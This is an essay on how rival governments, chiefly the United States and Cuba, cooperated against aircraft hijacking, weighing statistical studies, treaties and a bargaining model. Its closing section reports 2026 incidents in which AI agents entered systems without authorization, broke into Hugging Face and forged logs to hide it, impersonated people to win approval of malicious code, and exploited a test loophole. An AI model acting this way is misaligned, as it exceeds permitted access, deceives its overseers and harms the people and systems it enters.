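The accord's contribution to this is hard to isolate because the United States changed several things at once. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. From 5 February, the FAA required police at every passenger checkpoint. The accord followed on 15 February. The Southern Airways hijacking helped bring about both the searches and the talks in Havana.

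In 1961 Halaby had thought searching everyone was too drastic, and the government accepted the idea in stages. In 1970 the major airlines began using weapon detectors on passengers who matched a profile of a typical hijacker. The profile had about a dozen characteristics, such as buying a one-way ticket and paying cash. In January 1972 the FAA told airlines to screen all passengers by at least one of four methods, but one of these was the profile, so an airline could comply without searching most people. In August it told them to search anyone who fitted the profile before letting them board.

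Hijackers were also losing interest in Cuba before 1973. In 1969, 96 per cent of those who hijacked American airliners wanted to go there, but by 1972 only 25 per cent did. Landes attributes this to news of how Cuba treated hijackers, some of it from hijackers who had returned home voluntarily.

Many of the other hijackers wanted money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000, and nobody has found him. Seventeen people tried to copy him, and the police killed or caught all of them. The eleven who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. A modification to the planes' rear doors also made the jump more dangerous. These attempts had ceased by the end of 1972 without any help from Cuba.

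### What the statistics can separate

Landes, an economist, assumed that a potential hijacker weighs what he might gain against the chance of arrest, the chance of prison after arrest and the likely sentence. He estimated how the last three were related to the number of American hijackings in each quarter, and to the number of days and flights between hijackings. A higher chance of arrest, a higher chance of prison after arrest and longer sentences were all associated with fewer hijackings.

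He also found evidence against the idea that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway. If its decline had merely coincided with more arrests in the United States, those arrests should have predicted hijackings abroad as well as at home, but they did not. He estimated that halving the number of foreign hijackings in 1968 to 1972 would have been associated with 19 to 23 fewer American ones, while catching 80 per cent of American hijackers, rather than the actual average of 45 per cent, would have meant 68 to 78 fewer.

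Landes estimated what changed in 1973 by fitting his equations to the years up to 1972 and projecting them forward with the chance of arrest held at its 1972 level. He projected between 41 and 60 more American hijackings by September 1976 than the 11 that took place, though his summary puts the upper figure at 67. He attributes about 55 per cent of the difference to searches that kept armed people off the aircraft or discouraged them from trying, and the rest to a higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun.

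The accord belongs in this second part because a hijacker who reached Havana could now expect a trial. But searches also contributed, since a crew could more easily doubt a hijacker's claim to be armed if he had walked through a metal detector. Landes adds that if only a quarter of hijackers had kept choosing Cuba, as in 1972, about three-quarters of the second part would be unrelated to the accord. On these figures, the accord prevented at most five to seven hijackings in almost four years, or about a ninth of the total.

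This figure may be too low. Once ransom hijackers had learned that escaping by parachute did not work, more of them might have taken the money to Havana, as the Southern Airways hijackers did. The authorities caught only 15 per cent of the 1968 hijackers within a year, largely because nearly all the others were in Cuba, so some of the effect of arrests, Landes's main result, is actually the effect of a safe haven.

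Screening was expensive. Landes puts its net cost at $194 million over the period, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, depending on how many of the prevented hijackings are attributed to the accord. The total came to about 26 cents per passenger, not counting time spent in queues. The accord cost almost nothing by comparison, so it was worth having even if it prevented only five hijackings.

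Dugan and colleagues, who are criminologists, analysed 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. They measured the number of days from each attempt to the next and estimated the *hazard*, which is the chance that the next attempt comes on a given day if it has not come already. Their model is

hazard = λ₀ × exp(β₁ × policies + β₂ × purpose + β₃ × context)

where λ₀ is a baseline that depends on the time since the last attempt, and each β shows how far a factor raises or lowers the hazard. For all hijackings, the coefficient for the measures of early 1973 is −0.949. This multiplies the hazard by e^−0.949, or 0.39, a fall of 61 per cent. The next table converts their other coefficients in the same way.

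| Hijackings | Coefficient for early 1973 | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.949 | −61% |
| From American airports | −1.598 | −80% |
| From other countries | −0.653 | −48% |
| To Cuba | −0.967 | −62% |
| Terrorist | −0.644 | −47% (not significant) |
| Not terrorist | −0.996 | −63% |

Dugan and colleagues had to test the "measures of early 1973" (metal detectors, police at checkpoints and the accord) as one because they began so close together. The results suggest that the accord was not the main cause of the fall in hijackings. Hijackings fell by almost half on flights from other countries, most of which the accord did not affect. The fall was only slightly greater for hijackings to Cuba than for hijackings in general, though the accord did not cover the 40 per cent or more of hijackings to Cuba that were of flights from other countries.

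They do give Cuba separate credit for making hijacking a crime. They associate this with a 34 per cent fall in the hazard of hijackings to Cuba, a result that is barely significant on a one-sided test. But they date the Cuban law to October 1970, and Cuba had signed Law 1226 in September 1969. According to Landes, American air marshals began flying on selected routes in the last quarter of 1970 and eventually numbered about 1,200. So the fall may have more to do with the marshals than with Cuban law.

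The same doubt applies to their finding that the chance of a hijacking to Cuba succeeding dropped from 86 to about 50 per cent after October 1970. They use the FAA's definition, under which a hijacker fails if the police arrest him as soon as he lands. Either more arrests by Cuban police or marshals stopping hijackers in the air could have caused the drop.

The data do not justify Dugan and colleagues' further conclusion that none of these policies affected terrorist hijackings. They estimate that the hazard of terrorist hijacking fell by 47 per cent after early 1973, but with only 123 cases they cannot rule out that it did not fall. They also cannot show that terrorists responded less than other hijackers did.

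### Hijackers who copied each other

Dugan and colleagues summarize Holden's 1986 study of copying among American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Holden found that each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to an average of two, with a median delay of 44 days. Copying accounted for 53 per cent of the transport attempts and 85 per cent of the extortion attempts. He found no copying of failed hijackings or of hijackings abroad.

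If Holden is right, a measure that makes hijackings fail also prevents some later ones, so even a moderately effective measure could end a wave quickly. Hijackers before 1971 had many successes to copy. Volpe and Stewart cite FAA figures showing that 77 of 100 attempts on American aircraft succeeded between May 1961 and December 1970. Copying would also help explain why hijackings fell so abruptly in 1973, but it makes the credit even harder to divide, because whatever prevented the first few hijackings that year would also have prevented imitations of them.

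Dugan and colleagues partly agree with Holden, finding that the hazard rises after several successes close together. They also report that it falls when any two attempts, successful or not, come close together, which would count against copying in general. But their table seems to show the reverse. The coefficient on days since the previous attempt is negative, so a longer gap goes with a lower hazard.

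Two earlier studies, by Chauncey and Minor in 1975, also credited the 1973 searches. Minor saw no major deterrent effect from anything the government did before that year, whereas Landes thinks arrests and prison sentences were already deterring hijackers. Neither Chauncey nor Minor tested their conclusions statistically, so Landes's evidence is better on this point.

### Treaties and terrorists

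The Hague and Montreal conventions are harder to evaluate than the accord. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking, and that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. They explain that terrorists switch methods when one becomes harder or riskier, and that governments have incentives to break promises to cooperate.

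Three years later, Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* tested six policies using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Its method, vector autoregression, relates the number of each kind of attack to earlier numbers of every kind, so it can detect terrorists switching from one kind to another. The study again found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but it also found that kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased.

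This is consistent with the case for the accord, which mainly concerned people who wanted to travel or to get away with a ransom. A fugitive who cannot hijack a plane to Havana has little reason to take over an embassy instead. The lack of a discernible effect also does not prove that the treaties did nothing. Countries joined them one at a time over many years, so there was no single date at which to look for a drop, as there was for metal detectors, which arrived at every American airport in the same month.

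Later reviewers have mostly combined these results. A 2006 meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, as described on the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions website, pooled five studies of airport security and found about six fewer hijackings per unit of time. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely cover the same events. None of this later work separates the effect of the accord from that of the searches.

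Attacks on aviation also became deadlier. *Civil Aviation Remains Vulnerable to Terrorism* (Visser, 1988) lists the worst incidents of 1985: a bomb killed 329 people on an Air India airliner, 60 died when troops stormed a hijacked Egyptian plane, and 19 died in attacks at the Rome and Vienna airports. The Montreal Convention had made bombing an airliner a crime, but a treaty about prosecution could do little to stop an unidentified bomber.

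### Punishing safe havens

The treaties also had no means of punishing a country that sheltered hijackers, and some of those countries had not joined. In the summer of 1972, hijackers took two American airliners to Algiers with $1.5 million in ransom. Algeria returned the money but not the hijackers. It did not join the Montreal Convention until 1995, according to Treaty Database's *Convention for the suppression of unlawful acts*.

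After the hijackings of September 1970, the United States had proposed that governments jointly cut off air services to such countries. Canada then helped draft a treaty. If any country, including one that had not joined the treaty, held hijacked passengers or planes or let hijackers go free, the members would consult and could suspend flights to and from it.

On 19 June 1972 the international pilots' federation called a 24-hour stoppage to demand action against safe havens. The stoppage grounded flights in much of Europe and elsewhere, though court orders kept most American pilots at work. The next day the UN Security Council called on governments to prevent hijackings and deal with hijackers, but it did not threaten sanctions.

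ICAO took up the matter in Rome on 28 August 1973, at a special Assembly and a diplomatic conference held at the same time. By then the American and Canadian plan had lost so much support that governments were discussing milder alternatives. The Nordic countries wanted an international body to investigate cases and make recommendations. Others wanted to write the duties of the Hague Convention into the Chicago Convention, so that every member of ICAO would have to accept them. The Soviet Union still wanted stricter rules on extradition. After more than three weeks the delegates had adopted none of these proposals.

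The plan came at a bad time. On 10 August, Israeli fighters had forced a Lebanese airliner to land in Israel because Israel wrongly believed that PFLP leaders were on board. The Assembly condemned Israel, and Arab governments could reasonably ask why they should accept sanctions for sheltering hijackers when a state had just seized an airliner itself. But the plan also had deeper problems. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could impose sanctions on a country that had not agreed to them. Many Arab and African governments expected to be the targets. And airlines from the countries imposing a boycott would lose money, even if their planes had never been hijacked.

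Countries that supported sanctions then tried to impose them without the others. In 1974 the US Congress authorized the president to suspend flights to any country that disregarded the Hague Convention. On 17 July 1978 the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan, meeting in Bonn, issued a short declaration on hijacking. Under the declaration, if a country refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or did not return the aircraft, the seven would stop their flights to it and try to halt flights from it. The Bonn Declaration was not a treaty and had no procedure for deciding when a country was at fault.

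In 1981 the G7 applied its 1978 Bonn Declaration on hijacking to Afghanistan. On 2 March, three men from a group opposed to Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, seized a Pakistani airliner and took it to Kabul. There they killed a passenger, a Pakistani diplomat, before flying on to Damascus. Pakistan released more than fifty prisoners to end the hijacking. Afghanistan, which had joined the Hague Convention in 1979, then gave the hijackers refuge. In July the G7 leaders declared that Afghanistan had broken the convention and proposed to suspend flights to and from the country.

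Only Britain, France and West Germany had air services with Afghanistan. Their agreements required a year's notice, so flights did not stop until late 1982. Afghanistan did not hand over the hijackers. Its government already depended on Soviet troops and was isolated from the West, so it had little to lose from the suspension.

The threat may have worked better on South Africa, which had more to lose. In November 1981, mercenaries who had failed to overthrow the Seychelles government escaped to Durban on an Air India plane. South Africa at first released most of them without charge. After protests from abroad, in which Western governments cited the Bonn Declaration, it charged them all with hijacking and convicted nearly all.

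### Cuba ends the accord

While these plans were failing, the accord with Cuba worked with no sanction except either country's right to end it. But Cuba had wanted the accord partly to stop people from stealing boats and exiles from attacking the island, and it soon became dissatisfied with the results on both.

In early August 1976 Cuba complained about four cases in which Cubans had stolen boats to reach the United States. It warned that it might regard a failure to punish those responsible as an American denunciation of the accord. The State Department offered to return two of the boats, which it described as small dinghies. It said the other two had never entered American waters and were presumably lost at sea. After investigating, it concluded that it did not need to do anything more because nobody had used firearms or threatened a crew.

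The reply was legally weak because the accord covered anyone who took a vessel from one country to the other, with or without force, so it could still apply when no firearms were used. Washington could argue that stealing a dinghy was a minor offence, but the accord was supposed to be strictly reciprocal. Cuba was expected to try or return Americans who arrived in stolen aircraft, and it could see that the United States would not do the same with Cubans who arrived in stolen boats.

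On 6 October a bomb destroyed a Cubana airliner soon after it left Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. Police in Trinidad arrested two men who had got off at Barbados, and Trinidad later handed them over to Venezuela. Venezuela also arrested two prominent Cuban exiles, Orlando Bosch and Luis Posada Carriles. Posada had worked for the CIA in the 1960s. A Venezuelan court later convicted the first two men but neither of the exiles.

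In a speech on 15 October, Castro blamed the CIA for the bombing and announced that Cuba was ending the accord, which would lapse on 15 April 1977 after the required six months' notice. The State Department denied any US involvement in the bombing or the other attacks Castro listed. It also rejected his claim that Washington had ignored an earlier warning about the accord, pointing to its reply of 17 August about the boats. It said it would hold Cuba "strictly accountable" if ending the accord encouraged hijackers.

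The department also said that the CIA had no prior knowledge of these attacks, a claim that was at least too broad. A CIA report of 22 June 1976, declassified much later, described a possible plan by Cuban exiles to bomb a Cubana flight between Panama and Havana. That was a different flight, and the report does not show that the agency helped anyone. But the Cuban government had suspected the CIA in 1961 on much thinner evidence, so it was very unlikely to accept the denial.

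Even so, the foreign minister, Roa, reacted fairly mildly to the American note. He remarked that it differed slightly in attitude from what Kissinger had said earlier about the crash. Harry Shlaudeman, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, wondered whether Roa was signaling that Cuba would like to talk to the next administration.

### Cooperation without an agreement

Cuba did not become a safe haven again after April 1977. It kept returning planes and passengers, and it imprisoned hijackers. In September 1977 Cuba and the United States opened diplomatic offices in each other's capitals, formally as sections of the Swiss and Czechoslovak embassies. The offices made it easier to discuss individual cases.

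The summer of 1980 tested this arrangement. About 125,000 Cubans had left for Florida from the port of Mariel that year, and some who soon wanted to go home hijacked several airliners, often by threatening to set fire to petrol, which metal detectors could not find. In mid-September Cuba announced that it would punish hijackers severely or return them. Two men hijacked a Delta airliner to Cuba the next day, and Cuba sent them straight back. An American court sentenced each to 40 years in prison, and the wave of hijackings ended.

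The hijackings ended soon after Cuba returned two of the hijackers, which is arguably better evidence for cooperation than anything from 1973. Searches had been compulsory for more than seven years and had not stopped these hijackers. But this is only one episode, and other changes may have contributed. American authorities had tightened security on flights from Florida, and the Mariel boatlift ended that month.

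The United States was slower to act against people coming the other way. For years it seldom prosecuted Cubans who arrived in stolen planes and boats. In a migration agreement of September 1994, the two governments promised to oppose the violent diversion of aircraft and vessels. In 2003, more than forty years after Cuba first asked for the return of people who fled in stolen planes and boats, American courts convicted the hijackers of two Cuban airliners, who received sentences of 20 years or more.

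### Whether rivals stopped using hijackers

The treaties dealt with what a government did after a hijacker landed. They dealt much less with governments that helped him beforehand, and the Soviet Union took advantage of this.

Wadi Haddad ran the foreign operations of the PFLP and organized the September 1970 hijackings to Jordan. On 23 April 1974 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the KGB had been in secret contact with Haddad since 1968. He said this gave the KGB some control over Haddad's section and let it use the section for Soviet purposes. Haddad was planning attacks on oil installations and on American and Israeli targets, and wanted special equipment. Andropov recommended a generally favourable answer.

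In May 1975 Andropov reported that a Soviet intelligence ship had handed over 53 automatic weapons, 50 pistols and 34,000 rounds of ammunition at night in the Gulf of Aden. The weapons were foreign-made, and Haddad was the only foreigner who knew where they came from. Vladimir Bukovsky, a former Soviet dissident, copied both letters in Moscow in 1992, when the Russian government gave him access to Communist Party files for a court case.

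By 1975 the Soviet Union had belonged to the Hague Convention for more than three years. Yet the KGB armed Haddad, knowing that he organized hijackings, while Soviet diplomats were asking other countries to extradite every hijacker. Haddad's group later hijacked an Air France airliner to Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976 and a Lufthansa airliner to Mogadishu, Somalia, in 1977. He died in East Berlin in 1978. The letters do not show that Moscow ordered or approved any hijacking, or that hijackers used the KGB's weapons.

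Soviet help for Haddad's group was hypocritical, but it probably did not breach the Hague Convention. The convention did not cover accomplices on the ground, and Haddad's hijackers did not land in Moscow. The Soviet Union could therefore benefit from the rules against hijackers who fled from it, like the Brazinskases, and still help a group whose victims were mostly Israeli and Western.

Other rivals behaved better, including India and Pakistan, which had quarrelled bitterly over the aircraft that hijackers blew up at Lahore in 1971. When Sikh separatists hijacked another Indian airliner to Lahore in September 1981, Pakistani commandos stormed it the next day without loss of life, and a Pakistani court sentenced the five hijackers to life imprisonment. The two countries remained at odds over Kashmir, and India continued to accuse Pakistan of supporting Sikh militants.

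China and South Korea had even less to do with each other. They had fought each other in the Korean War and had no diplomatic relations, and China recognized only North Korea. On 5 May 1983 six armed Chinese citizens seized an airliner carrying 105 people from Shenyang to Shanghai, wounded two of the crew and forced it to land at an American army base at Chuncheon in South Korea.

China and South Korea had never negotiated with each other, but both belonged to the Hague Convention, which gave them rules to follow. Two days after the hijacking, South Korea let a 33-member Chinese delegation led by Shen Tu, the head of China's civil aviation authority, fly to Seoul. Shen asked for the passengers, the crew, the plane and the hijackers. On 10 May the two sides signed a memorandum that used both countries' official names. Until then, China had avoided using South Korea's. The passengers and most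 of the crew went home the same day, and the plane followed later.

South Korea kept the hijackers, who wanted to go to Taiwan. It recognized Taiwan's government as the government of China and did not want to offend it, but it also hoped for better relations with Beijing and could not simply let the hijackers leave. So South Korea refused to extradite them and tried them itself, as the Hague Convention allowed. A court sentenced the six to between four and six years in prison. In August 1984, after little more than a year, South Korea released them and sent them to Taiwan, which welcomed them as heroes.

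## Why adversaries cooperated on hijacking

In 1961 the United States refused Cuba's offer to exchange hijackers, but by the end of 1968 it was making much the same offer itself. Cuba then took four years to agree. Neither government's opinion of the other had improved, so something else must have changed. Accounts of the period give five explanations, and most writers combine several. These explanations imply different things about when the two sides should have agreed and who should have resisted, so they can be tested separately.

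### Both sides had become victims

The most common explanation is that hijacking came to hurt both governments. Porat (2024), in *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States*, places the turning point at an incident, evidently the Southern Airways hijacking, that threatened both countries and left them with a more balanced view of the problem. Teishan Latner, a historian of the American left and its dealings with Cuba, similarly writes in a summary of his research on OUPblog that the governments' "mutual discomfort" led to a rare collaboration, which the hijackers had not intended.

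The dates partly support this. Each government asked for the return of hijackers when it was losing aircraft and showed much less interest when it was receiving hijacked aircraft. But both countries were already victims in August 1961, and they agreed only to return each other's planes and boats, not the hijackers.

Being a victim of hijacking gave a government a reason to act, but not every victim wanted strong measures. West Germany was among the governments the PFLP had threatened in September 1970, yet it joined France in opposing an American proposal for sanctions against states that detained passengers for blackmail or let the hijackers responsible go free. In *Hijacking US Initiative in the ICAO Council*, Stevenson, the State Department's legal adviser, attributed their opposition to their relations with the Near East.

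By 1972 the United States was losing aircraft, while Cuba was mainly worried about stolen boats, exile raids and its reputation. The Cuban political scientist Hernández (2022), in *Stolen flights. “Hands up” again? (II)*, doubts that Cuba's persistence persuaded the Americans. He thinks Washington signed for its own interests and because flying had become unsafe around the world. The timing fits this view, because Cuba had been offering an agreement on its own terms since 1969.

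### Sheltering hijackers had lost its value

Another explanation is that Cuba no longer gained much from protecting hijackers. In the mid-1960s it was encouraging armed revolution across Latin America and could see a hijacker as an ally. After Guevara died in Bolivia in 1967, Castro gradually gave up this policy and tried to restore relations with neighbouring governments. Latner's *Revolution in the Air* adds that Cuban immigration officials regarded many of the Americans who arrived as criminals rather than revolutionaries.

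Most of the hijackers had expected a hero's welcome, according to the journalist Brendan Koerner, but many went to prison. In *Possible Actions Against Countries Which are Uncooperative on Hijacking*, a paper that a committee of senior American officials sent to Nixon late in 1970, Irwin counts 21 who later left Cuba and faced prosecution in the United States.

But Cuba still had reasons to protect some hijackers. Irwin thought that Castro valued his image as a model for revolutionaries and was unlikely to be hard on people whose motives he considered political. Latner writes that Black radicals often got asylum, and that the Cuban government paid their living expenses while they settled in or went to college. Hernández says that Cubans respected their convictions without always sharing them, and that giving them asylum was different from encouraging hijacking.

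This explanation fits Cuba better than the United States, which still found it useful to shelter Cubans. A 1966 law gave Cubans who reached American soil a fast route to citizenship. Latner considers the law a powerful incentive to come by any available means, including hijacking, and the accord did not repeal it. For Washington, the change was in the number of hijacked aircraft going each way.

The explanation also doesn't account for Cuba's delay of more than three years. Cuba was jailing hijackers and had passed Law 1226 by the autumn of 1969, but it made no agreement until 1973.

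### Détente had made agreement cheap

Porat also links the accord to *détente*, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s. Nixon and Kissinger wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and China, and did not want a quarrel over an issue like hijacking to get in the way. Cuba was aligning its foreign policy more closely with the Soviet Union's and had its own reasons to avoid trouble.

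Détente may partly explain the agreement. After Nixon visited both Beijing and Moscow in 1972, a narrow agreement with Castro was less remarkable than it would have been in 1969. But Nixon had also won re-election three days before the Southern Airways hijacking, so he had less reason to worry about the votes of Cuban exiles, and the two effects are hard to separate. Détente had not softened his attitude to Cuba itself. He had once ordered Kissinger never to raise the possibility of any compromise with the Cubans.

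Rivals also cooperated on hijacking when there was no détente. The United States and Cuba exchanged an airliner and a patrol boat four months after the Bay of Pigs. In September 1970, twenty months before Nixon went to Moscow, Washington asked for Soviet help over the PFLP's hijackings. *Telegram From the Department of State* instructed the American embassy in Moscow to request Soviet intervention if any of the planes landed in Baghdad.

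Better relations did not make governments willing to act against their friends. Irwin expected the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia to refuse if the United States asked other countries to suspend flights to Cuba, despite their "hard and loud demands" that hijackers be extradited. Cooperation did not require détente, though détente may have made it easier for Nixon to sign.

### The United States had pressed its own norm on others

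In Porat's view, the United States used its position as a superpower to turn its own idea of hijacking into an international rule. *Criminalizing Insurgents* (Zoller 2018) follows the process in detail. A small group of State Department lawyers, working with Frank Loy, wanted to get American fugitives back from Cuba, so they promoted the rule that a hijacker was an ordinary criminal, whatever his cause. Zoller argues that this rule also denied groups such as the PFLP combatant status under the laws of war and became a model for later treaties against terrorism.

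The Americans were much less successful in getting their way on what governments must do with hijackers. At the ICAO subcommittee in February 1969, even Britain and France wanted to keep the right to refuse extradition. Zoller credits Loy's group with then suggesting that a state that refused should prosecute the hijacker itself. If so, the Americans proposed the central rule of the Hague Convention, but only because they could not get mandatory extradition.

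They had even less success with sanctions. Loy invited officials from fifteen major aviation countries, most of them allies, to Washington in December 1969, and at least five delegations rejected sanctions outright. In April 1971 French and Soviet delegates argued that ICAO was a technical organization and should leave sanctions to the United Nations.

Zoller describes Loy's meetings as *transgovernmental* relations, a concept from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. In such relations, officials of similar rank in different governments coordinate policy directly, with little involvement from their superiors. Neither Kissinger's staff nor the State Department's Near East bureau took part in the ICAO negotiations, so the lawyers could discuss jurisdiction and extradition without having to settle American policy on Israel. But the lawyers could not persuade other governments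 to give up powers they wanted to keep. The concept hardly applies to the accord with Cuba, since American and Cuban officials of similar rank were not talking to each other.

Washington also did not think it could force other governments to cooperate. Irwin reviewed possible penalties, from trade embargoes to passport restrictions, and concluded that American economic sanctions would be costly and might not change much. Military force was the only penalty the United States had left to use against North Korea, North Vietnam and China. Sanctions on Lebanon would have hurt a fairly moderate Arab government that Washington was trying to support.

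Cuba is the hardest case for this explanation. Loy had hoped that a treaty would put pressure on Cuba, but Cuba did not join it and obtained a separate accord that included an article against raids by exiles.

### Airlines and pilots had forced governments to act

Airlines and pilots had obvious reasons to demand action, and they helped start the negotiations. According to Zoller, Loy's most determined ally was Knut Hammarskjöld, the head of the airlines' international association. In September 1968 Hammarskjöld asked ICAO's Assembly to take up hijacking, and it agreed. Unions and trade associations then lobbied the delegates for a treaty without a political-offence exception, but the delegates generally paid them little attention. The pilots' 1972 stoppage did not lead to sanctions.

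The American airlines had also been slow to press for action. Koerner writes that they thought they had hijacking under control when Cuba was the usual destination. They had few procedures for dealing with hijackers and usually relied on paying ransoms.

Pilots and transport workers could have done more by refusing to serve particular countries. But Irwin reports that they had generally held back to give governments a chance, and suggests that a hint from Washington might well start a boycott. The government was then considering how it might use the unions, so they were probably not forcing it to act.

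### A simple model

The explanations about harm and the value of shelter can be combined in a simple model. Suppose two countries are considering an agreement under which each will prosecute hijackers who arrive from the other. Assume that the agreement stops all hijackings between them. A country accepts it when

b × n(in) < c × n(out)

Here b is the value to the country of sheltering one arriving hijacker, and c is the harm to it from losing one aircraft. n(in) is the number of hijacked aircraft that arrive, and n(out) is the number that leave. The left side is what the country gives up by agreeing, and the right side is the harm it avoids.

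Let b be 1 and c be 3 for both countries. The table shows what each would give up and save.

| Situation | Aircraft to Cuba | Aircraft from Cuba | United States | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | 0 | 12 | 12 against 0: refuses | 0 against 36: accepts |
| August 1961 | 3 | 12 | 12 against 9: refuses | 3 against 36: accepts |
| Around 1969 | 40 | 2 | 2 against 120: accepts | 40 against 6: refuses |
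| Around 1969, with b = 0.1 for Cuba | 40 | 2 | 2 against 120: accepts | 4 against 6: accepts |

The values of b and c and the figure of 2 aircraft leaving Cuba are illustrative. The figure of 40 is roughly the number of American aircraft that hijackers seized or tried to seize in 1969, most of them bound for Cuba.

With these values, both countries accept only if each receives fewer than three times as many aircraft as it loses. The flows were more uneven than this in both 1961 and 1969, but in opposite directions. When Cuba receives 40 aircraft and loses 2, it accepts only if its b falls below 0.15, because 0.15 × 40 equals 3 × 2. Cuba must care very little about keeping hijackers, though it doesn't have to become hostile to them.

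The model may also explain why the Soviet Union, whose n(in) was close to zero, could support strict rules so readily. JTA's *USSR Anti-hijacking Law Decreed Two Years After Leningrad Trial* reported that the first Soviet law specifically against hijacking covered people who landed foreign planes on Soviet soil as well as those who seized Soviet planes. The part about foreign planes would seldom have applied.

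A country that would lose from an agreement might still accept it in return for something else. In the third row of the table, Cuba loses 34 and the United States gains 118, so Washington could have compensated Cuba and still gained. The accord's articles on exile raids and immigration can be seen as such compensation. In early 1961 Cuba would have gained 36 and the United States would have lost 12, so Cuba could have compensated Washington. That August, Guevara suggested several concessions on other matters, but Washington did not want them. These comparisons are very rough because the two governments' gains have no common unit.

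Compensation may also explain the delay between Law 1226 and the accord. If Cuba placed no value on most hijackers, it could jail them without an agreement, and it did. It had little reason to promise Washington it would do so unless it got something in return. Washington was already getting its planes and passengers back. Irwin counted almost sixty American aircraft and more than fifty others hijacked to Cuba since 1962, with no deaths or lost planes, and called this "well nigh miraculous". The Southern Airways hijacking showed how easily that luck could end, and it probably made Washington willing to give more in exchange for an agreement. It did not create Washington's interest in one, since in the model Washington would have accepted an agreement in 1969 even if c had been only 0.1.

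### What the model leaves out

The assumption that an agreement stops all hijackings is false. If it stops only a fraction s of them, the country saves s × c × n(out) but still gives up the full value of shelter, because it must prosecute the hijackers who keep coming. In the last row of the table, Cuba then accepts only if 4 < 6s, so the agreement must stop more than two-thirds of hijackings. The accord alone probably had a smaller effect, although governments had to decide based on what they expected, not on later estimates.

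The model also gives every hijacker the same value. But Cuba viewed a Black Panther very differently from an armed extortionist, and the United States might have been glad to return a Cuban murderer while keeping a dissident. A country gives up less under a rule that lets it choose between returning a hijacker and prosecuting him than under one that requires his return. The Hague Convention allowed that choice, which made it acceptable to Western European governments.

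Concerns unrelated to the number of aircraft, such as Nixon's fear of seeming to reconcile with Castro or Cuba's insistence on equal treatment, could have prevented an agreement that would benefit both countries in the model.

The model also leaves out third countries. An agreement with Cuba is worth less to the United States if hijackers can go to Algeria instead. And the model assumes that each side will keep its promises, but each had to watch how the other treated successive cases. Cuba eventually ended the accord partly because of the United States' handling of those cases.

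### Conditions for cooperation

Judging from the history, five conditions made agreement easier. For each one, there is an episode in which its absence made agreement harder.

1. **Hijacking harms both sides.** In August 1961 Cuba was suffering most of the harm, and the United States refused to exchange hijackers.

2. **The offender has little strategic value.** In August 1969 PFLP members hijacked a TWA airliner to Damascus. Zoller recounts that Syria released the passengers except for two Israeli men, whom it kept to exchange for two of its air force pilots in Israeli captivity. For six weeks, American officials tried to change Syria's mind through the Italian embassy, the airline, the United Nations and ICAO. They failed, and Syria got its pilots back in December. It also freed the hijackers, who had brought it something worth having.

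3. **Someone can identify the offender and hold him.** In September 1970 the PFLP controlled the desert airstrip in Jordan where it held its hostages. The American chargé in Amman saw no point in asking Jordan or the Arab League for help, because governments had so little influence over the hijackers, according to the State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings by the Popular Front*. A promise by Jordan to prosecute them would have been of little use while its police could not reach them. Identification was the difficulty with the bomb that destroyed a Swissair plane that February. Swiss prosecutors suspected a Palestinian group, but Zoller notes that nobody ever stood trial for it.

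4. **The duties leave each state some discretion.** Other governments rejected the American proposal of February 1969 for mandatory extradition, but accepted the choice that the Hague Convention gave them.

5. **The talks stay apart from other disputes.** The talks between the United States and Cuba stalled in 1970 over illegal emigration and Guantánamo. This condition does not require an agreement to be about hijacking alone, since the 1973 accord also dealt with exile raids and stolen boats. But these were similar crimes that each government could punish without changing its wider policy. Governments in the Americas had a comparable problem in early 1971, when Argentina and Brazil wanted a treaty against terrorism in general. As Zoller describes, six delegations walked out, and the other thirteen adopted a narrower treaty on attacks on diplomats with the minimum number of votes.

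These conditions come from a few cases, and cooperation did not always require all five. China and South Korea cooperated in 1983 without the first or the fifth. Hijackers were not taking South Korean planes to China, and South Korea was considering its wider relations with Beijing. But the two governments only had to apply the Hague Convention, which is easier than negotiating a new rule.

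## AI agents cross borders and rivals begin to talk, 2025 to 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI agents running on models from the American company OpenAI took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters article of 5 September in the Jerusalem Post, calls them rogue agents. Other agents also entered systems without authorization that year, and some of them became a problem for a foreign government, as a hijacker does by landing abroad.

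In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Australia later named an OpenAI agent as the intruder.

In the best-known incident, in July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and forged logs to hide what they had done. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise at the time. OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July in its technical report, published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

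Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their agents. In August it emerged that during a British security test, an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

Chinese models have caused some concern too. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites a finding by the American firm Frontier Security that the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, which does not show that it entered anyone else's systems. She also mentions a paper co-written by the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

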